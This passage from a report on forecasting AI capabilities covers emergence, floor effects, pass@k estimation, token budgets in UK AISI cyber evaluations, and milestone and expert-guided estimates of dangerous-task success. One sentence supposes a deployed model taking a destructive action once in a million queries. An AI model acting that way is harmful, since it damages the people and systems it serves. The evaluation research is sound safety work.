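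The Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the answers. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option out of four scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, it scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 every time. A model can therefore halve its average Brier score just by becoming less confident. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the score fell before the tipping point, but not below the 0.75 that a model gets by giving every option equal probability. The same effect may explain some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo saw in LaMDA.

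MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice tests, so their floor is chance level, where guessing can hide faint ability. Once loss fell below the tipping point of 2.2, scores climbed gradually. A developer who tested often enough would therefore have had some warning between the first rise and full competence, but none before the first rise. Du and colleagues add that the 2.2 figure is specific to their text and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and that larger models may or may not have further tipping points.

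### One run jumps, many runs shift gradually

Most graphs of emergence show a single model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained many copies that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. Their small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 or so copies split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did so badly.

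As the models grew, the share of successful copies and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result stayed low and then rose sharply. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a jump, though by chance they could have seen a fairly smooth line. The copies still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer. Both camps were therefore partly right, because the probability of acquiring the skill changed smoothly while each model either had it or did not.

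The probabilities also changed abruptly at one point. No copies succeeded below a minimum size, but above it some did, well before most copies could. A developer could therefore use a batch of small training runs to learn that a skill is within reach before a typical model has it. A single run could miss the skill by bad luck even if another run at the same size would show it, but training many copies of a frontier model would be far too expensive.

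Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, randomly reset part of its final layers in 80 different ways, and trained each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, almost every version scored near zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20%, nearly all versions scored at least as well as guessing. However, the models in the low cluster could not produce an answer in the required format. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn a format abruptly, but it is much weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

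*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. The study used copies of the Pythia models saved throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. When the task was to continue a repeated string, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

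The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that controls which earlier tokens a model uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 components from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the missing performance. This makes it hard to attribute the jump to the metric, since changing part of the model was enough to produce most of the improvement.

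A probability can multiply many times while remaining "very small", as the first rows of the table above show. A second set of experiments gives stronger evidence because it tracked loss, which is on a logarithmic scale and so would show such growth. Small models had to compute 16 output bits, each determined by three of 16 input bits. The loss on individual output bits stayed level for long periods and then dropped. Each drop happened because the model had learned which inputs mattered for that bit. When the researchers nudged the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

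These results come from toy problems and models thousands of times smaller than current ones, and they concern only the training stage that Pachocki's loss curves measure. They show that sudden learning happens, but not how common it is among the abilities that matter for safety. A large task might draw on hundreds of small skills that a model learns at different times, which could make the overall curve smooth, or it might depend on one skill that the model learns last, which could make the improvement sudden.

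The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others persist, for example as results that split across random seeds. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested. The mirage explanation is convincing for long answers that must match exactly and much less convincing for examination questions, and it fails for skills that depend on a model finding one particular internal mechanism.

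### Smooth quantities and unpredictable scores

The claim that progress is "really smooth" may mean that ability grows gradually, that a forecaster could extend the curve to future models, or that a tester could measure the growth from a model's answers alone. These claims need separate evidence, because a forecaster could correctly predict a sudden jump but miss a bend in a smooth curve.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the mirage paper, studied how multiple-choice scoring makes performance less predictable. They examined five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer among all possible continuations. They then checked how closely the result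 tracked training computation after each step in turning this number into a score.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the starting quantity was highly predictable from computation, with a correlation above 0.75 for roughly 90% of questions. Limiting the model to the listed options and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one cut that share to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it to right-or-wrong accuracy reduced predictability again.

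A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives 40% to the correct answer out of four. If the remaining 60% is spread evenly, each wrong option has 20% and the model gets the question right. If all 60% is on one wrong option, the model gets it wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that, for the same probability on the right option, the probability on wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not cancel out this variation. A model may also give more probability to both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so that its score stays flat even though its probability on the right answer has risen.

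In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project to see how often benchmark scores follow a simple trend as pretraining loss falls. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy to read, had no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Only the S-shaped curves resemble emergence, so the result is much stronger evidence that scores are hard to forecast than that they jump suddenly.

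Small changes in method also altered the trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in another, which differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one project saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they acknowledge that better technique may make forecasts more reliable.

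*Small-Scale Experiments (2026)*, a more recent review, reports that well-chosen metrics reduce such irregularities but do not eliminate them. It also cites evidence that pretraining loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the architecture or tokenizer changes. A developer who changes the data between model generations can't rely on that correspondence.

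### Forecasting an ability that no model yet has

Forecasting is hardest when every available model scores at chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues created one by finetuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Finetuning moved the bend in the curve towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. By varying the number of examples, they could measure how the bend shifted and work backwards to estimate where it would be for a model that had only a few examples in its prompt.

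Their formula for performance has a flat part and a rising part:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the floor, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the pretraining loss at which the bend occurs. With D finetuning examples, they modelled the position of the bend as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the data. They then set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

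Snell and colleagues tested the formula on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted it to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, nearly all of which were still at the floor, and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast bend was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then removed the most capable copies from the data and repeated the forecasts to find out how early the method worked.

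| Benchmark | What it tests | Extra computation needed to reach the bend |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Examinations in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues could forecast the point where MMLU scores start to rise using only models trained with less than a quarter of the computation of the first model to pass that point. If a developer quadrupled its computation every year, that would give about a year's warning on MMLU and roughly half a year on CommonsenseQA. One forecast for GSM8K narrowly failed, although an earlier one based on weaker models had succeeded. Forecasting is far easier once models score above the floor. Snell and colleagues contrast their fourfold lead in computation with the thousandfold lead that OpenAI achieved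 on a task where small models already had some success.

They also made a forecast they could not check. Meta's two smaller LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, and the one with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16%. Their method put the bend at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, if Meta had continued to scale up on the same data.

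The finetuning result from Snell and colleagues is the best evidence in the dispute that a threshold can be both real and foreseeable. The continuous metrics still showed a bend, which fits the view that capabilities arrive abruptly, but finetuning could reveal differences between models that scored at the floor, which fits the view that progress is smooth. Snell and colleagues don't know whether finetuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. They also warn that it may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. To use the method on a dangerous capability, a tester would also need worked examples of the dangerous task.

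Random variation between runs doesn't necessarily prevent forecasting either. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts for individual seeds, with calibrated intervals. It is easier to forecast a run while observing it than to predict it from other runs.

### What an outside tester can measure

Token edit distance and larger test sets require only a model's answers and an answer key. The Brier score and the probability of the correct choice require the probability the model assigns to each option. The method of Snell and colleagues requires model weights that the tester can finetune, preferably from several points in training, and Baherwani and colleagues had to alter the internal workings of their models. A developer has all of this access to its own models. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies may see scores stay at the floor while the developer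 can see improvement.

Even full access to a model's probabilities helps only when the tester knows which text to look for. An addition problem has one correct answer, so the probability of that answer is a good measure of progress. But there are many ways to break into a computer network, and the probability of any particular sequence of commands is a poor guide to whether a model will find one that works. Token edit distance has the same weakness, since a successful attack may look nothing like the reference solution. For open-ended tasks, a tester can instead give credit for intermediate steps, or let the model try many times and estimate a small chance of success from the results. Hu and colleagues developed the use of repeated attempts into a method called PassUntil. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), testers can use PassUntil on small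 models to predict the chance of solving an individual problem, and they don't need the models' probabilities if they can recognise a correct solution.

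## Low scores caused by small budgets and few attempts

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it too few attempts or stopped it too early. In the second case, the test's limits cause the floor effect, and anyone willing to give the model more attempts or more time can get a higher score.

### How many attempts a rare success takes

If a model completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

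pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% in 10 attempts, 10% in 100, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A tester who allows ten attempts will almost always miss a success that a user making 3,000 attempts would usually get.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reported that the share of problems solved kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt result by any system was 43%.

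To estimate pass@k, a tester makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimator that Chen and colleagues use is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. It is tempting to put the observed rate c/n into the first formula instead, but the answer is then too low on average. For a task with p = 10%, the true pass@10 is 65%. With ten attempts, the tempting method averages 49%, while the estimator averages 65%.

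Both methods return zero when no attempt succeeds (c = 0), and small probabilities take many attempts to measure. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, a tester needs about 3/p attempts to be fairly sure of seeing even one success, by the rule of three. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100/p attempts, or 100,000 attempts at a single task when p = 0.1%.

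### Sampling until the model passes

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PassUntil. Instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance, the tester samples answers until r of them pass, notes the total number of attempts K, and estimates the probability of passing, p, as r/K. Easy problems finish quickly, so most of the sampling goes to hard ones. The method can in principle measure any probability above zero, but Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after 100,000 attempts. Such a small r makes the estimate rough. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7%, because an occasional early pass produces a very high value.

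Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The small ones passed some tasks at rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero, and the rates rose steadily with size. Hu and colleagues then fitted a curve of the form

p = e^(−hN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and h and α are constants. It has the same shape as the exact-match curve in the mirage argument. They fitted it problem by problem on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, with some help from the models' loss on the hardest problems, and predicted the results of the largest model.

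| Test | Model series | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 1 | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2 | 4.40% | 4.28% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 2 | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films) | 2 | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The small error in the first row is probably luck, given the other three rows, and the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit. The Emoji Movie result is more interesting despite its larger error, because researchers had cited that task as an example of emergence.

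The formula failed on eight tasks that test whether a model can pick up unusual patterns from its prompt. On five, performance grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted. The other three lacked data because the smallest models had no passes in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues could fit the accelerating curves afterwards but did not predict them. They also proved that chained steps can't cause the acceleration, since multiplying steps that each follow the formula slows growth on this scale. More sampling therefore revealed steady growth under the floor, as those who believe in smooth progress would expect, but not all of that growth was predictable.

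### Forecasting rare events from small samples

A tester can afford 100,000 short answers from a small model, but not 100,000 long runs by an AI agent. For the agent, the tester can instead extrapolate from fewer attempts.

For any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. Across a benchmark, the average success rate often improves much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to the many tasks with tiny success rates. A forecast therefore depends mostly on the hardest tasks, whose success rates are the most difficult to estimate from a small sample.

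The usual way to forecast pass@k is to fit a straight line to it on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the tasks' success rates, and use more of their attempts on the hardest tasks. Their forecasts were closer than those of older methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task. Their method assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures. It also assumes that every task has some chance of success, so the forecast rises towards 100% with more attempts even if the model can't do a few of the tasks.

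Developers have a similar problem with rare harmful behaviour, because they test a model on thousands of queries and then deploy it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability p that a given query produces a harmful answer, which can be measurable even when no harmful answer has appeared. They convert it to a score,

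ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

They tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasting the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts were wrong by much more than that. Forecasts were too low, which gives false reassurance, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled all the scores, not just the highest.

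Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, and they drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies could succeed more often than they forecast. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that direct evaluation still cannot estimate severe, rare behaviours precisely, and lists several newer methods that try to.

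### What larger token budgets revealed

A small token budget can also lower scores. An agent works through a task by running commands, reading the results and trying again, and it has to stop when its token budget runs out. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how much this cut-off affects scores.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs per task and could submit answers repeatedly within a run. In half of the runs it was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

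| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

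The gains in software look small because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

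The effect was clearest in cybersecurity. AISI used 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness, and allowed up to 50 million tokens per run. All ten models tested were still improving at that limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks in that study went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million.

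These late successes raised the estimated time horizons. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the best models, it rose from about 2 hours to 14. Across models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, at 2.5 million tokens, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. A rate 60% faster would mean doubling every 2.9 months.

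A small token budget affects long tasks most because they take more tokens to complete. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though this varied a lot. No model with a budget under 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

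The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May 2026, AISI explained that it kept the 2.5-million-token limit partly because, without it, recent models succeeded too often to calculate their horizons. The limit had kept scores within the range the test could measure. The July estimates at 50 million tokens come from a statistical fit near the top of that range, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

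### Whether newer models gained more

AISI's summary states that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, and the detailed results support this for some kinds of task. McFadyen and colleagues ranked models by release date and by how quickly their success rose with the budget once they had begun to solve tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94 for the cyber tasks, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and 0.20 or lower for the other three benchmarks. These figures are rough because most of the benchmarks had only six models.

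Where the pattern holds, tests with a fixed budget underestimate each new generation's ability by more than the last one's. Scores could then flatten while the models continued to improve. Conversely, a tester who raises the budget between two generations might mistake the effect of the extra tokens for a jump in ability.

A model's score can depend on whether it uses its token budget in one long run or several shorter ones. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens among ten runs raised average success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that on open-ended tasks, agents improved quickly at first and then more slowly, until one long run did worse than independent attempts. A tester who tries only one way of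 dividing the budget may still underestimate the model.

### A floor that a better-funded user does not face

A run at AISI's 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluations become expensive because testers must repeat these runs across many tasks and models. At $10 a run, giving ten models five attempts each at all 71 cyber tasks would cost about $35,000. An attacker with a single target could spend the same money on 3,500 attempts. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

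The upper bound on a model's success rate after a score of zero, such as 6% after 50 failures, therefore applies only to the budget the tester used. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a difference that could move it across a capability threshold. Falling prices have a similar effect over time because more users can afford larger budgets, even if the model stays the same.

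Testers can check whether a low score comes from the model or from a small budget by raising the budget until the score stops rising. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score within its 100-million-token limit, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to a lack of capability. Better tools might still have raised the score. A score that is still rising at the limit is only a lower bound. Readers of published results often can't make this check, because 42 of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed did not state a token limit.

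### When extra attempts are useful

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k answers is correct, which assumes that someone can identify the correct one. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when Chen and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to find a working program, but only 44.5% when they chose the answer the model had given the highest average probability.

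An imperfect check limits accuracy no matter how large the budget is. Suppose each attempt has probability p of being correct and passing the check, and probability f of being wrong and passing anyway. The first answer to pass is then correct with probability p/(p + f), however many attempts it took. If p is 0.1% and f is 1%, that probability is about 9%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models more often wrote programs that passed a basic set of tests but failed a thorough one. Some of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. With a penalty for wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

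The objection has less force where success is easy to recognise. A proof checker does not accept a false proof, and an intruder can usually tell whether a stolen password works. This is one reason to take the cyber results seriously, although repeated failures against a live network may alert its defenders. Academic questions are harder to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, including one that the model later abandoned. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work, so thousands of attempts would be impractical for most people.

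When the danger is an accident, such as a deployed model taking a destructive action once in a million queries, the damage occurs whether or not anyone is looking for that action or recognises it.

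## Does partial credit predict full success?

Testers can learn from a failed attempt by recording how far it got. Partial credit is any score between fail and pass, such as the number of steps a model completed. It gives early warning only if models that earn more of it are closer to finishing the task.

### What a failed attempt can reveal

The simplest form of partial credit is a count of completed steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps in a fixed order, and a model completes 16 and fails at the 17th. The pass rate is zero, but the tester knows where the run stopped and can see whether the next model gets further. The tester learns nothing about steps 18 to 32, because the model never reached them.

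A tester can get around this by dividing the task into milestones and starting new attempts at each one, with the earlier work already done. Multiplying the success rates at each milestone estimates the chance of completing the whole task, even if no model has ever done so.

Writing a research report or software rarely follows a fixed order of steps, so testers often grade the result with a rubric, a list of requirements that each earn points. Even when every submission falls short overall, the points show which parts of the work a model can do.

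If the result of a task is a number, the tester can place it on a continuous scale between a starting point and an expert's result:

score = (starting result − model's result) / (starting result − expert's result)

For example, if an expert cuts a program's running time from 100 minutes to 40 and a model cuts it to 85, the model scores 25% because it saved 15 of the 60 minutes that the expert saved. A test that required the model to match the expert would record only a failure. But the first 15 minutes may be much easier to save than the last 15, so a score of 25% does not mean the model is a quarter of the way to matching the expert.

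### Estimating the chance of a success that nobody has seen

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tried to estimate how often an agent would complete a dangerous task that it had never completed in testing. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) later checked two of those methods on tasks with measurable success rates.

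The tester begins with ordinary runs of the whole task. If none succeeds, the tester divides the task into milestones that the agent has to complete in order. One of Google DeepMind's tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, divides neatly into downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The agent attempts each milestone many times, starting as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The starting point can be a solution written by a person, which is what Phuong and colleagues used, or one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is then

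P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the success rate at one milestone, given that the agent has completed the one before.

Milestones make the estimate much more precise. Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent completes each one 10% of the time, so its true success rate is 0.1%. In 100 full runs, the tester would see no successes about 90% of the time, and the typical error of the estimate would be 0.3 percentage points, three times the true rate. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the typical error falls to about 0.05 points. This takes roughly as much testing as 100 full runs if each milestone is a third of the task. Højmark and colleagues proved that the milestone estimate never has a higher variance than the estimate from full runs, provided that the agent must complete every milestone in order.

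### Turning expert help into a probability

An agent may fail every attempt at a milestone, which makes the whole product zero. In such cases, Phuong and colleagues used a human expert in a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the agent generates N possible actions, and the tester sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of turns.

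The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Picking action number i gives the agent log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, which is 1 bit for the first action, about 2.6 for the second and about 3.6 for the third. The tester adds up the bits and estimates the agent's chance of succeeding alone as 2^(−bits), which equals the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. If the expert picks the first action, then the second, then the first again, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or about 4%.

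This formula treats 1/(i(i + 1)) as the chance that an unaided agent would have chosen action i. These chances add up to one over an infinite list and fall as i rises, which seems reasonable, but they are assumed for convenience rather than measured. Even when nearly every action on the list would work, the formula gives the agent only a 50% chance of choosing the first one.

### Ten tasks with known success rates

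Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten tasks in which agents used a command line, ran Python code and solved logic and maths problems. Each subtask depended on the result of the one before, which should have suited the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the older GPT-3.5 attempted four. The agents made 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts at each milestone.

The researchers scored the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, an agent had to submit the correct value for every milestone in order. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. Six of the ten tasks show the range of results:

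| Task | Milestones | Success, final answer only | Success, strict rule | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it, edit it again | 2 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Fix a program and use its output | 2 | 40% | 30% | 36% | 5% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 5 | 79% | 46% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Analyse a table of food sales | 2 | 95% | 73% | 77% | 5.5% |
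| Calculate quantities of freon | 2 | 91% | 58% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

Under the strict rule, the milestone estimates were good. The measured rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one task, and the two overestimates, of 6 and 4 points, were small enough to be due to chance.

When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were too low, and on seven tasks the measured rate was outside the interval. Two of those seven misses were by less than two points, which could easily be luck, since the measured rates come from only 100 runs. But on the freon and folder tasks, the estimates were 35 and 40 points too low. Agents can reach a correct answer without passing through the milestones the tester expected. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a large program with several bugs, where a programmer could sensibly start with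 any of them.

Nine of the ten tasks had success rates of at least 20%, because the researchers needed successes to compare the estimates with. The method is meant for tasks where success is much rarer, and only the program-editing task comes close. The milestone estimate for that task was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%, but GPT-3.5 got three correct answers in 100 runs. At a true rate of 0.3%, an agent would get three or more less than 1% of the time.

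The program-editing task also shows that the estimate depends on the starting point. Only seven attempts at the first milestone had succeeded, all with poor solutions, and every attempt at the second milestone began from one of these. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution, the estimate rose to 4.3%, above the measured rate under either rule.

Expert best-of-N underestimated the agent's success rate on all ten tasks, often by a wide margin. The agent completed the doubling task 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%. Eight first-choice picks produce that estimate, because each counts as 1/2 and (1/2)⁸ is 1/256. The estimates were low even though the average excluded failed guided runs, which should have raised them.

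No other formula based on the same bits would fix this. Each extra step adds at least one bit, so adding twenty trivial steps to an easy task divides its estimate by about a million while barely changing the agent's real chance of success. It would be better for the expert to use the fraction of candidate actions that would make progress as the success rate for the step. The same researchers tried this on the folder puzzles, and the estimate rose from 0.4% to 37%.

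The percentages describe models that are long out of date, but the biases would affect newer models too, because they come from the arithmetic and from tasks with more than one solution. Both methods erred mostly by making models look safer than they were, which is the worse kind of error for a safety test.

### Later ways to estimate from single steps

Success on single steps best predicts success on a long task when the steps are alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs according to fixed rules. Every agent received the same strategy, so the researchers knew the correct move at each step. They could measure the success rate on a random sample of steps and use it to estimate the success rate and cost of a full run before starting it. The error rate per step stayed stable as the number of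 disks grew.

An attack on a computer network has neither advantage. There may be many good actions at each point, and a late step may require a different skill from an early one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore uses judgement to estimate success in attacks from benchmark tasks. In one of its prompts, the respondent reads a description of a benchmark task and imagines that it is the hardest task a model can consistently solve. The respondent then estimates how often attackers with access to that model would succeed at one step of an attack, and gives a minimum and a maximum. The prompt also includes the attackers' success rate without AI and the time they would lose to the model's errors. This method allows for unequal steps, but the answers are forecasts that nobody can check against a count of real attempts.

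Højmark and colleagues recommended that testers borrow from the statistics of rare events. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach, measuring failures under conditions where they are common enough to count and extrapolating to conditions where they are rare. It also counts some of the rare failures directly as a check, in one case finding 8 in 100,000 runs. The estimates become less certain the further they are extrapolated.

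### Two models that complete 60% of the steps

A hypothetical attack has ten steps, and a run ends at the first failure. Two models, A and B, both complete six steps on average. Model A is about 90% reliable at every step, so 37% of its runs reach the end and the rest stop at many different steps. Model B succeeds at step 7 only once in a thousand attempts but never fails at any other step, so nearly all of its runs stop after six steps.

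Suppose both models' odds of passing any imperfect step then rise 4.5-fold each year, as in the worked example at the start of the report.

| Year | Model A: average steps | Model A: runs completed | Model B: average steps | Model B: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 37% | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8.8 | 79% | 6.0 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 9.7 | 95% | 6.1 | 2% |
| 3 | 9.9 | 99% | 6.3 | 8% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 99.7% | 7.2 | 29% |
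| 5 | 10.0 | 99.9% | 8.6 | 64% |

Model A is close to mastering the attack in year 0, while model B does not complete half of its runs until more than four years have passed. Model B's step count hardly changes for the first three years, although its odds of passing step 7 rise about 90-fold. Partial credit also has a floor effect here, at 60% instead of zero.

A tester can tell the two cases apart by looking at where the runs stop and how many finish. If every step were equally hard, a model that averaged six steps out of ten would finish more than a third of its runs, and the chance of seeing no complete run in 20 would be about one in 10,000. A score of 60% with no completions in 20 runs is therefore strong evidence of a bottleneck.

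The tester can then start new attempts directly at step 7, without repeating the first six steps. Even so, model B would need about 1,000 attempts on average to pass step 7 once. It also helps to start some attempts at step 8, with step 7 already solved. If the model easily completes the remaining steps, one improvement at step 7 could take it from completing no attacks to completing them reliably. If it gets stuck again, it is further from completing an attack than its step count suggests.

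### Step counts on a simulated network attack

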